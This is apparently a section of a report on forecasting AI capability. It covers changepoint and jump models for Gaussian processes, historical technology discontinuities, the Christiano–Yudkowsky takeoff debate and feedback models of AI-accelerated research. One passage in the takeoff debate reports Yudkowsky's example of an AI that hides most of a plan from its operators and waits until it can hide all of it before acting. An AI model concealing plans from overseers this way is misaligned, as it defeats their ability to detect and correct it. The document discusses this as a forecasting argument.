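The most direct repair is to cut the correlation at the changepoint. Garnett, Osborne and Roberts (2009), in *Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints*, give a kernel for a break so drastic that earlier readings carry no information about later ones. For a break at date d, it is

k(a,b) = k₁(a,b) if both dates are before d

k(a,b) = k₂(a,b) if both dates are at or after d

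k(a,b) = 0 otherwise

The heights on the two sides of d are independent, so practically every curve jumps there. The two sides can also have different length-scales and vertical scales.

Forecasters seldom know d, so Garnett and colleagues treat it as one more uncertain parameter. They make a forecast for each of many possible dates, then average the forecasts, giving more weight to dates that explain the data well.

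In the earlier example with noiseless readings of 0 and then 1, the squared exponential kernel extrapolated the rise and forecast 1.95. Adding a break between the readings changes the forecast to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The second reading is about 8 million times as probable with a break as without one, so a forecaster who gave the break a prior probability of 1% would become almost certain of it. But if each reading has an error with standard deviation 0.2, the ratio drops to 23, and the forecaster's probability of a break rises only from 1% to 19%.

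In a demonstration by Garnett and colleagues, a curve suddenly became larger and more wiggly. An ordinary Gaussian process kept making confident but badly wrong forecasts. The changepoint version stayed accurate, and the standard deviation of its forecasts grew roughly tenfold. They also tried the method on yearly low-water levels of the Nile from 622 to 1284. The method found a changepoint around 720–722, shortly after the Egyptians built a new gauge in 715, but it also suggested several others where the data were merely rough. They plotted these forecasts but did not compare their errors with those of an ordinary Gaussian process. The journal version, *Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints and Faults*, extends the problem to faults.

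The same kernel can give a future jump some probability if the prior for d extends past the last reading. With a 1% chance of a break in the next two months, the chance of a one-unit rise over that time is about 1 in 420, compared with 1 in a billion under the squared exponential alone. The 1 in 420 figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% and the vertical scale of the new regime. The new regime's level also doesn't depend on the old one, so a break is as likely to lower the series as to raise it, even though a record of the best AI so far can't fall.

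### A gradual switch

Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, built a system that searches through combinations of kernels and describes the best one in English. It is known as the Automatic Statistician. Its changepoint kernel switches gradually between regimes:

k(a,b) = w(a) k₁(a,b) w(b) + (1 − w(a)) k₂(a,b) (1 − w(b))

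w(t) = ½ (1 + tanh((d − t)/s))

This is the kernel for one curve fading out as another fades in. The weight w on the old curve falls from 88% a time s before the changepoint to 12% a time s after it. A small s makes the switch look like a jump.

The fading has the awkward side effect of reducing the model's prior uncertainty about the level during the switch. At d, both curves have a weight of one half, so if they have the same vertical scale, the variance of their sum falls to its minimum, half the usual value. When Lloyd and colleagues tested how well various methods filled gaps in a series, changepoint kernels did worse at the changepoints, which they attributed to the rigid shape of the switch.

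They also tested forecasts on 13 real series, training each method on the first 90% of a series and scoring it on the rest. One series, from a call centre, contained a large discontinuity. The errors on that series, relative to the best method, were:

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Automatic Statistician, version built for simple explanations | 1.0 |
| Sum of squared exponential kernels | 1.8 |
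| Automatic Statistician, version built for accuracy | 3.0 |
| Changepoint kernels | 3.5 |
| One squared exponential kernel | 22.6 |
| Straight line | 28.8 |

A changepoint kernel did much better than a single smooth kernel, but a sum of smooth kernels with no changepoint did better still. Across the 13 series, changepoint kernels beat the sum on three, tied on three and lost on seven. Much of the single smooth kernel's poor performance on the call-centre series therefore seems to come from using only one length-scale. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) similarly describes how one length-scale has to smooth the data within each regime and also accommodate the jump, so the fitted curve smooths across the jump. In a sum, a kernel with a short length-scale can fit the jump while another follows the slow trend.

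### Using data from one side only

Newer methods mostly estimate surfaces with sudden jumps, such as the output of an engineering simulation. *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021) introduced the jump Gaussian process. To estimate the surface at a point, the method searches the nearby data for a boundary and uses only the data on the same side as the point. A straight line is usually a good enough approximation of the boundary because the method needs it only near that point.

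*Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into two simpler steps. One chooses how large a neighbourhood to use around each point. The other sorts the data into groups with different output levels and gives the Gaussian process each point's group as an extra input. Either step alone improved accuracy greatly, and using both improved it further. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) instead lets a limited number of nearby readings each have their own shift, so that readings from the other side of a jump don't distort the estimate.

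These methods work well because they have data on both sides of the jump. In a forecast, nobody can tell which side a future reading will fall on. Even immediately after a jump, there is only one reading on the new side, and a method that allows for a few outliers may well treat it as an outlier.

### Starting again after each changepoint

Online changepoint detection updates the forecast as each reading arrives. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, which is the number of readings since the last changepoint, by assigning a probability to each possible value. A hazard function H gives the chance that a run of a given length ends at the next step. In the simplest version, H is constant and equals one divided by the average number of readings between changepoints.

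When a new reading arrives, the algorithm updates these probabilities as follows:

1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the new reading was, using only the earlier readings in that run.
2. Multiply the result by the previous probability of that run length.
3. Assign a share 1 − H of the product to a run that is one reading longer.
4. Add up the remaining shares, H times each product, and assign the total to a run length of zero, which means that the next reading will start a new regime.
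5. Divide everything by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.
6. Forecast the next reading under each run length, and average the forecasts using the new probabilities.

Suppose that H is 10%, and that just before a new reading there is a 90% chance that a run of five readings will continue and a 10% chance that a new regime is about to start. If the run continues, the new reading should be on the trend line with a standard deviation of 1 point. A new regime could start much further away, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Steps 1 and 2 then give:

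| New reading | Chance that the old run continued | Chance that a new regime started |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points above trend | 87% | 13% |
| 3 points above trend | 37% | 63% |
| 4 points above trend | 2% | 98% |

After a reading 4 points above trend, steps 3 to 5 give an 88% chance that the current run contains only that reading, a 2% chance that it contains all six, and a 10% chance that another regime is about to start. The forecast moves close to the new reading. Its interval also widens, because one reading determines the new level less precisely than five readings determined the old one. In well-drilling measurements, Adams and MacKay found the same widening after each abrupt change in the rock. An ordinary Gaussian process does not widen its interval in response to a surprising reading.

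The original algorithm assumes that readings within a regime are independent, which poorly describes a series with a trend. In *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010) therefore fitted a Gaussian process within each regime. They also chose the hazard and kernel parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, because the algorithm's performance is very sensitive to them. The kernel parameters stay the same across regimes in one version and can change at each changepoint in another.

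Saatçi and colleagues tested the models on the Nile record, on the movements of a dancing honey bee, and on daily snowfall at Whistler in Canada. They scored forecasts of the next reading by the negative logarithm of the probability density given to the actual value, so lower is better:

| Model | Nile | Bee dance | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same normal distribution every time | 1.49 | 4.54 | 1.47 |
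| Gaussian process | 1.19 | 8.02 | 1.48 |
| Gaussian process with changepoints | 1.19 | 4.54 | 1.17 |
| Gaussian process with changepoints and changing parameters | 1.15 | 4.19 | −1.98 |

Adding changepoints to the ordinary Gaussian process made no difference on the Nile record. On the bee data, they improved its score greatly, but only to the level of a baseline that ignores the order of the readings. The most impressive result is the snowfall score of the model with changing parameters. The model's squared error was 0.618, practically the same as the 0.614 of a Kalman filter, a standard linear forecasting method, so its better score came from making narrower forecasts at the right times. During a dry spell, a model can raise its score a lot by putting nearly all its probability very close to zero snow.

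Changepoint models can also raise false alarms. In a test on share prices, the model sometimes gave a changepoint a high probability, then lowered that probability when more data arrived. A forecaster who acted on the first estimate would still have been misled.

The same method of updating run lengths is still used, for example in *BLAST* (2025), which detects changes in sequences of images. The method also assigns a probability to future changes. With a constant H of 10% per reading, the chance of at least one changepoint over the next three readings is 27%. H is hard to choose for frontier AI because a record of it has perhaps one or two changepoints in its entire history, whereas the bee data had four in the training period alone. Each new regime also starts from the prior rather than the latest level, as with the first changepoint kernel.

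### Letting the length-scale change

A forecaster who expects faster movement, but no break, can let the length-scale change. Garnett and colleagues do this by changing the speed of the clock. If the length-scale is β₁ before date d and β₂ afterwards, they replace calendar time t with

u(t) = t/β₁ before d

u(t) = d/β₁ + (t − d)/β₂ from d onwards

and use an ordinary kernel with a length-scale of 1 on the new clock. If the length-scale falls from one year to two months, the clock speeds up sixfold. The curve remains continuous at d, so there is no level jump. Afterwards it moves faster in both directions and returns to the trend line sooner, so this isn't a good model of a lasting rise in the pace of progress either.

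Flu forecasters could use a length-scale that varied over the year because they knew when winter would come. Nobody knows when AI breakthroughs will come, but a forecaster can assign probabilities to different length-scales. Suppose that, for the next two months, the forecaster gives a 95% probability to a length-scale of one year and a 5% probability to a length-scale of two months. The probability of a one-unit rise in those two months is then about 1 in 150. Almost all of that probability comes from the shorter length-scale, so it depends on the 5% figure, which the forecaster has to guess.

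Garnett and colleagues also allow a change in the vertical scale by multiplying a smooth curve by one constant before d and another afterwards. This can produce a jump, but oddly, the jump's size depends on how far the curve is from the trend at d. If the constant triples, a curve that is 0.3 above the trend jumps to 0.9 above it, while a curve exactly on the trend does not jump.

### Heavier tails, equally smooth curves

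A Student-t process replaces the joint normal distribution of a Gaussian process with a joint Student-t distribution. A parameter ν controls how heavy the tails are, and the model approaches a Gaussian process as ν grows. Shah and colleagues show that drawing a curve from a Student-t process is equivalent to drawing one from a Gaussian process and multiplying its distance from the mean at every point by the same random number. This stretches or shrinks the whole curve vertically, so a squared exponential kernel still gives smooth curves with no jumps.

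The forecast mean is the same as for a Gaussian process with the same kernel, but the variance is multiplied by

(ν + q − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

where q = (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

Here n is the number of readings and q measures how surprising they were, after allowing for their correlations. The average value of q is n, and when q equals n the variance is unchanged. A larger q widens the forecast and a smaller one narrows it.

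With ν = 4 and the noiseless readings of 0 and 1, q is 36.5 and the standard deviation of the forecast triples, from 0.038 to 0.12. But the forecast remains at 1.95, because the model still extrapolates the rise. If the rise was a level jump and the next reading is also 1, the forecast misses by 8 standard deviations instead of 25. Under the model, a reading that low has a probability of about 1 in 30,000.

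Before any data, the Student-t process makes jumps much more likely. With the same kernel and ν = 4, a one-unit rise over two months has a probability of about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in a billion for the Gaussian process. This extra probability comes from curves with a large multiplier. These curves move quickly all the time, so a calm record makes them implausible. After ten readings with ordinary scatter, the probability of a reading 6 standard deviations above the forecast falls from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 140,000. With more data, the forecasts approach those of a Gaussian process. This is a serious flaw for a series with rare jumps, because a few calm years are normal for such a series.

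Shah and colleagues compared the Student-t process with the Gaussian process. On snowfall data from Whistler, the Student-t process had a slightly larger squared error (10.5 against 10.2), but its log likelihood, which rewards well-judged uncertainty, was much higher (25.7 against 4.0). On simulated data with heavy-tailed noise, its squared error was smaller (5.7 against 9.5). A forecaster who doesn't know how variable AI progress is has good reason to use a Student-t process, but it does not replace a model of jumps.

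### Adding a jump term

A more honest model of occasional jumps adds them explicitly:

X(t) = G(t) + J(t)

G is a continuous Gaussian process, and J is a compound Poisson process that jumps λ times a year on average, with jump sizes drawn from a distribution F. *Well-posed Bayesian Inverse Problems with Infinitely-Divisible and Heavy-Tailed Prior Measures* (2016) shows that this combination covers a broad class of random curves. Any random curve that can be split into any number of independent, identically distributed parts, and whose jumps arrive at a finite rate, is the sum of a fixed curve, a Gaussian process and a compound Poisson term.

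Maleki Almani, Shokrollahi and Sottinen (2023), in *Prediction of Gaussian Volterra Processes with Compound Poisson Jumps*, derive the exact forecast for many choices of G, including Brownian motion. For a time h ahead,

mean = forecast of G + jumps so far + λhμ₁

variance = variance of G's forecast + λhμ₂

where μ₁ is the average jump size and μ₂ is the average squared jump size. To obtain the full distribution, they calculate the forecast for no further jumps, one, two and so on, and weight each by its Poisson probability, e^(−λh)(λh)ⁿ/n! for n jumps.

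This model meets the two main needs of a forecaster of AI capability by giving a future jump a definite probability and keeping past jumps in the forecast permanently, instead of predicting a return to the old trend. If F contains only positive sizes, every jump is upward.

As Maleki Almani and colleagues point out, the variance of this process still doesn't depend on the observed values, so a jump doesn't make the next forecast less certain unless the forecaster revises λ or F. Their formulas also assume that the forecaster can watch the process continuously and so see exactly when it jumps. A forecaster who gets a reading only every few months has to infer whether a high score came from a jump, a steep climb or an error.

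### Where the jump rate comes from

A forecaster has to estimate λ from very few events. Suppose the record contains k jumps in T years. One common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, a default prior that here has the effect of adding half a jump to the count. The chance of at least one jump in the next h years is then

1 − (T/(T + h))^(k + ½)

For a four-year record and a forecast six months ahead, this gives:

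| Jumps counted in four years | Chance of another within six months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% |
| 2 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 33.8% |

Both the first reasoning models in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 are candidates, which would make two jumps in roughly four years and give a chance of about 25%. But the second was a clear jump only on Anthropic's own index. A forecaster interested in the whole industry might reasonably count one, which gives 16%. Someone who treated o1-mini and o1 as separate jumps could count three. Extending the record back to GPT-2, about eight years, with the same two jumps would reduce the chance to 14%. The count depends on the series, the starting date and how large a rise has to be before it counts, and the formula can't settle any of these. (Longer histories of other technologies could supply a base rate, with similar problems of definition.)

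Even with an agreed count of two jumps, the rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.6 jumps a year. A record with no jumps would give only an upper limit on the rate. For example, if jumps came more often than three every four years on average, a four-year record would have less than a 5% chance of containing none.

### A forecast in two parts

To turn the jump rate into a forecast, let the smooth part of the model forecast the trend line six months from now, with a standard deviation of 2 index points. Suppose a jump adds 5 points on average, close to the two candidates (4.7 and 5.8 points on their respective indices), also with a standard deviation of 2. If two or more jumps are treated as one, counting two past jumps gives a forecast with two parts:

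- With a probability of 74.5%, the score is on the trend line, with a standard deviation of 2 points.
- With a probability of 25.5%, the score is 5 points above the trend line, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

The central forecast hardly changes. The median is only 0.8 points above the trend line, but the top of the 95% interval moves from 3.9 points above it to 8.7, while the bottom stays at nearly 4 points below. The largest differences are in the chances of high scores:

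| Score six months ahead | No jump term | One past jump counted | Two past jumps counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 points above trend | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| At least 5 points above trend | 0.6% | 9% | 13% |
| At least 8 points above trend | 0.003% | 2.3% | 3.7% |

Whether the forecaster includes a jump term at all matters much more here than whether the count is one or two.

A jump term would also have improved the forecast for Mythos Preview, though not enough to predict it. In February 2026, a forecaster might have counted one jump, of 4.7 points, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The formula would then have put the chance of another jump in the next two months at 8%. With the same standard deviations as above, the probability of a score at least 5.8 points above the trend would have been about 3%, compared with 0.2% without the jump term.

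The jump term would have helped more once the April score was known. The chance that a jump had occurred would have risen to 79%, and the forecast for Mythos 5 would have been about 160, compared with 156 or 157 from the fixed trend line and an actual score of 161.3. Adding the weaker Opus 4.7 to the series would have cut the chance of a jump from 79% to 44%, so the jump term works best on a series of the developer's strongest models.

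The size distribution is even harder to justify than the rate, because two observed jumps are too few to show which distribution is right. In the two-part forecast, the probability of a score 20 points above the trend is about 1 in 70 million. Suppose instead that jump sizes follow a power law that starts at 4 points, with the chance of exceeding any given size falling to a quarter each time the size doubles. The median jump is then 5.7 points, which fits the two candidate jumps about as well. But 4% of jumps exceed 20 points, so the chance of one that large within six months is about 1%.

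## How likely is a jump, and would a fast takeoff be one?

Very large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and the arguments that AI will be an exception are inconclusive. But a fast takeoff could happen without a jump. If AI speeds up AI research, capability could rise without a break and still far exceed forecasts based on the past trend.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

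The researchers examined 38 trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. They found a jump of more than 10 years in 20 of the trends, and one of more than 100 years in 15. Many of these came from patchy records in which the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events caused a jump of more than 100 years that was also a clear break from the earlier trend.

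AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. But the data for some trends covered only short periods, and those trends may have jumped at other times.

These counts are hard to turn into a probability for AI. On average, each trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. The rate per year gives a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. The rate per data point gives about 9%, because the ECI had about seven record-holders a year between o1 and Claude Fable 5. The two estimates differ so much because the records of older technologies often have decades between data points.

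Both figures refer to jumps far larger than any yet seen in AI. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, and the first reasoning models were about nine months ahead of theirs. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, even a ten-year jump would be about 17 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 27 hours to nearly 4 million hours, or about 2,000 years of full-time work. The earlier estimate of a 16% to 25% chance of another jump within six months refers to much smaller jumps, so it is compatible with AI Impacts' much lower rates.

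### What caused the largest jumps

Some of the ten events were predictable from other data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. A smooth model of the crossing record would have missed the jump, but separate smooth models of planes' speed and range might have predicted it.

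Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

Nuclear weapons were harder to predict from a trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum mass of material to work, and came from a research project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

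AI Impacts found jumps of more than 10 years in 13 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. It found them in only two of six trends in measures closer to what a product is for, such as how much cotton one person can process in a day, and none of those jumps was larger than 100 years. A broad index like the ECI is probably closer to the second kind of measure, although six trends are not much evidence.

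Some jumps also started a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. So the old pace may not resume after a jump, even though it apparently did after Mythos Preview.

### Is advanced AI an exception?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, is unusually likely to involve a jump. Several have fairly short replies:

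| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence may depend on one simple insight that nobody has found yet | People have discovered many simple things, and large jumps have still been rare |
| Once one AGI exists, its developer can quickly run huge numbers of copies | The same is true of all software, and the copies usually replace something only slightly worse |
| AGI may introduce an important ability that no earlier system had | If the ability is important, broader measures such as profit should already show progress towards it |
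| An AI that matches people at their best skills will be far ahead on others | People can usually combine the AI's strengths with their own before it can replace them |
| An AI slightly better than people may be worth far more than one slightly worse | People differ in skill, so AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks |

Another argument is that a small improvement can make a technology much more valuable if it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts replies that competition should make value for money rise more gradually. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as a slightly slower one. Gun makers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to build it, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, and value for money would not jump even if speed did. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since they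 were a jump in power per kilogram but not clearly in power per dollar. This reply does not address the worry that an AI's abilities could jump, whatever they cost.

The most influential argument for a jump compares humans with other apes. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. This suggests that a small change in a mind's design can greatly change what it can achieve. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for building cities or rockets. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Much of our later success may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence.

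AI Impacts finds none of these arguments convincing but considers the question open. In several of its replies, it essentially argues that other technologies have the same feature and rarely jump, so these replies are only as strong as the historical record behind them.

### The dispute over takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that change would be continuous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long predicted a sudden takeoff, replied to the essay point by point in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the original essay.

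Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He expects developers to see AGI coming and invest heavily, leaving few easy improvements for one project to discover suddenly. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

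"Slow" is a misleading name for this. In the chat, Christiano describes AI that doubles the speed of the whole research effort, then doubles it again in perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into the 12 months after the first.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI systems will come first but denies that their effects will be proportional to their capabilities. He argues that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Similarly, he notes that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thinks regulation would keep early AI from changing the economy much, so world output could stay on trend until a catastrophe.

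In his example of concealment, an AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of it, and could then act. A small gain in ability would therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, and test scores might give no warning of it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the human–ape comparison shows. Christiano, like AI Impacts, argues that evolution wasn't selecting for useful minds, whereas AI developers are trying to build them, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change opened up many new abilities at once, so such changes must exist. The comparison is good evidence that a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that developers will find such a change all at once, and it is only one case.

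Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in Go while using few new ideas. Christiano expected the progress to look regular after accounting for DeepMind's much larger research budget, though he admitted he didn't know the details.

Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would improve step by step and speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. That has happened, and by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research itself. This is some evidence for his view but doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky was most confident about what happens after AI passes human level. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

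Christiano's test can also classify a smooth takeoff as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. For example, if AI's part starts very small and triples every year while the rest grows by 3% a year, world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's part grows tenfold every year instead, world output rises by only 26% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI's part grows at a constant rate in both cases.

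### A smooth curve can still surprise

One of Yudkowsky's best illustrations of sudden change does not contain a jump. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team gradually pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the neutron level repeatedly rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another 12 inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. With k at only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

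The past trend would have revealed little about the coming change, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an outside source adds one neutron in each generation. With k = 0.999, the level settles at 1,000 neutrons. If k then rises to 1.001, the next generation has 1,002, which is hardly noticeable. But the level never settles again, tripling in about 700 generations and continuing to grow exponentially. Fermi could predict the change because he understood the physics, while someone who had only the graph would probably have expected another plateau. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not claiming AI must behave like uranium.

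Progress that feeds on itself more strongly can surprise even a forecaster who expects exponential growth. Let C be AI capability, and suppose that

dC/dt = C²

Under ordinary exponential growth, dC/dt is proportional to C, so the percentage growth rate is constant. Here the percentage growth rate is itself proportional to C, because more capable AI speeds up the research. Starting from C = 1 at t = 0, the solution is

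C = 1/(1 − t)

The curve is smooth at every time before t = 1, when it goes to infinity. At t = 0.8, C is 5. A forecaster who knows the exact level and slope at that moment could extend either a straight line or a straight line in logarithms:

| Time | True value | Straight line | Straight line in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8.75 | 10.6 |
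| 0.99 | 100 | 9.75 | 12.9 |

Both forecasts are fairly good at first and then badly wrong, even though the curve is continuous throughout. They fail because they hold the slope, or the percentage growth rate, constant at its value at t = 0.8.

A flexible smooth model helps only a little. Suppose a forecaster has exact readings of log C at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a very long length-scale gives practically the same forecast as a fourth-degree polynomial through the five points. At t = 0.95 it predicts C = 12, but the true value is 20. With a shorter length-scale, the forecast starts to return to the prior mean.

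The same curve is easy to forecast on a 1/C scale, where it becomes the straight line 1/C = 1 − t. Any two exact readings then give the correct forecast of 20 for t = 0.95, and a Gaussian process fitted to 1/C with a straight-line mean would do equally well. But to choose this scale, the forecaster has to know how strongly capability speeds up its own growth, and small errors in the readings change the forecast a great deal. If the reading at t = 0 is exact, the forecast for t = 0.95 is 13 when the reading at t = 0.8 is 10% too low and 35 when it is 10% too high.

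In a discussion of *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky similarly argued that feedback would amplify small irregularities, so nobody could calculate the path of a takeoff. A commenter replied that the same uncertainty should make him less confident that the takeoff would be abrupt.

Assuming accelerating growth can also be a mistake. Grace found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed a curve like 1/(1 − t) that goes to infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve. Then the growth stopped, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

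An epidemic also drives its own growth, but epidemiologists know much more about why that growth changes. A compartmental model accounts for immunity, so it captures both the early exponential growth and the later slowdown. AI modellers need a similar model of how capability affects research, but they have far less data to build one.

### Models that include the feedback

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built one of the most detailed models of this kind. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Progress depends on effective compute, which is the product of three quantities:

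effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. In his model, AI takes over more research tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up improvements in both software and chips.

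With his best-guess values, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the research and about five if it does. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median is about three years, and 80% of the simulations fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He thinks that AI far beyond human ability would probably follow within another year. The model assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, so a takeoff this fast doesn't require a break in the curve. (Davidson separately adjusts his own forecast to allow for breaks that the model can't represent.)

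A feedback model, which includes AI's effect on research, can still underestimate the pace of change. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses such a model, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

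They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, much as one can find a Gaussian process's posterior by discarding every curve that misses the observations. They were forecasting when AIs would become so good at research that a company would rather have only AIs than only the best human researchers. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to be a factor of only 1.2.

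Simple extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extended a linear trend in AI's research taste (roughly, its skill at choosing what to investigate), and another extended an exponential trend in how much staff say AI raises their productivity. After considering all the evidence, every forecaster in the group expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the forecaster most optimistic about AI progress had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Much of the change came from learning how fast progress already was, since even the forecasts without further feedback changed a lot. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

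Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the same METR assessment to ask how much AI must be helping researchers. Overall capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. For algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour.

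Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would initially have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine to double the pace of progress. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research is faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. By the same reasoning, the fourfold gain they reported for Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress by about 50% to 67%. This is between the roughly 30% implied by Anthropic's figures and Greenblatt's 75%.

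Cotra writes that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on what happens to the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up.

### What could slow the feedback

Some parts of AI research can't go much faster no matter how much thinking AI does. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Davidson's report, cites training runs that take months and chip factories. Millions of AIs doing research might quickly finish all the work that doesn't depend on training runs or new chips, and then have to wait.

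Economists often model such bottlenecks with a formula like

output = (aHᵖ + (1 − a)Mᵖ)^(1/p)

where a is the weight of tasks that still need people, H is the amount of work done on those tasks, and M is the amount done on automated tasks. H and M both start at 1, so output does too. The parameter p, usually written ρ, determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Davidson uses a value of −0.5.

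If AI can do half the tasks and does ten times as much work on them, output rises only 2.3 times. Even infinite work on those tasks would raise it only fourfold. The limit is 1/a², where a is the share of tasks AI can't do, so output could rise 100 times when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times at 99%. In this formula, bottlenecks keep the limit low for a long time, and it then rises quickly as AI automates the last tasks. Bottlenecks could therefore make a takeoff later but also steeper.

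Feedback can also run out. In a discussion with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky describes *sustained strong recursion* as replacing growth that depends on time, y = F(t), with growth that depends on its own results, dy/dt = F(y). If F is flat or has an upper limit, progress does not explode. This is why a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, doesn't become ever more powerful when used to improve itself. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

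The most important unknown is probably whether AI improves faster at research than research becomes harder. Suppose the latest doubling of AI capability took six months, and each doubling makes research three times as fast but the next doubling twice as hard. The following doublings then take 4 months, 2.7 months and so on, and all future doublings together take a year. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the following ones take 8 months, 10.7 months and so on, and progress slows down. A forecaster who had seen only the six-month doubling could not tell which would happen.

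## How soon after a change begins would a forecast notice it?

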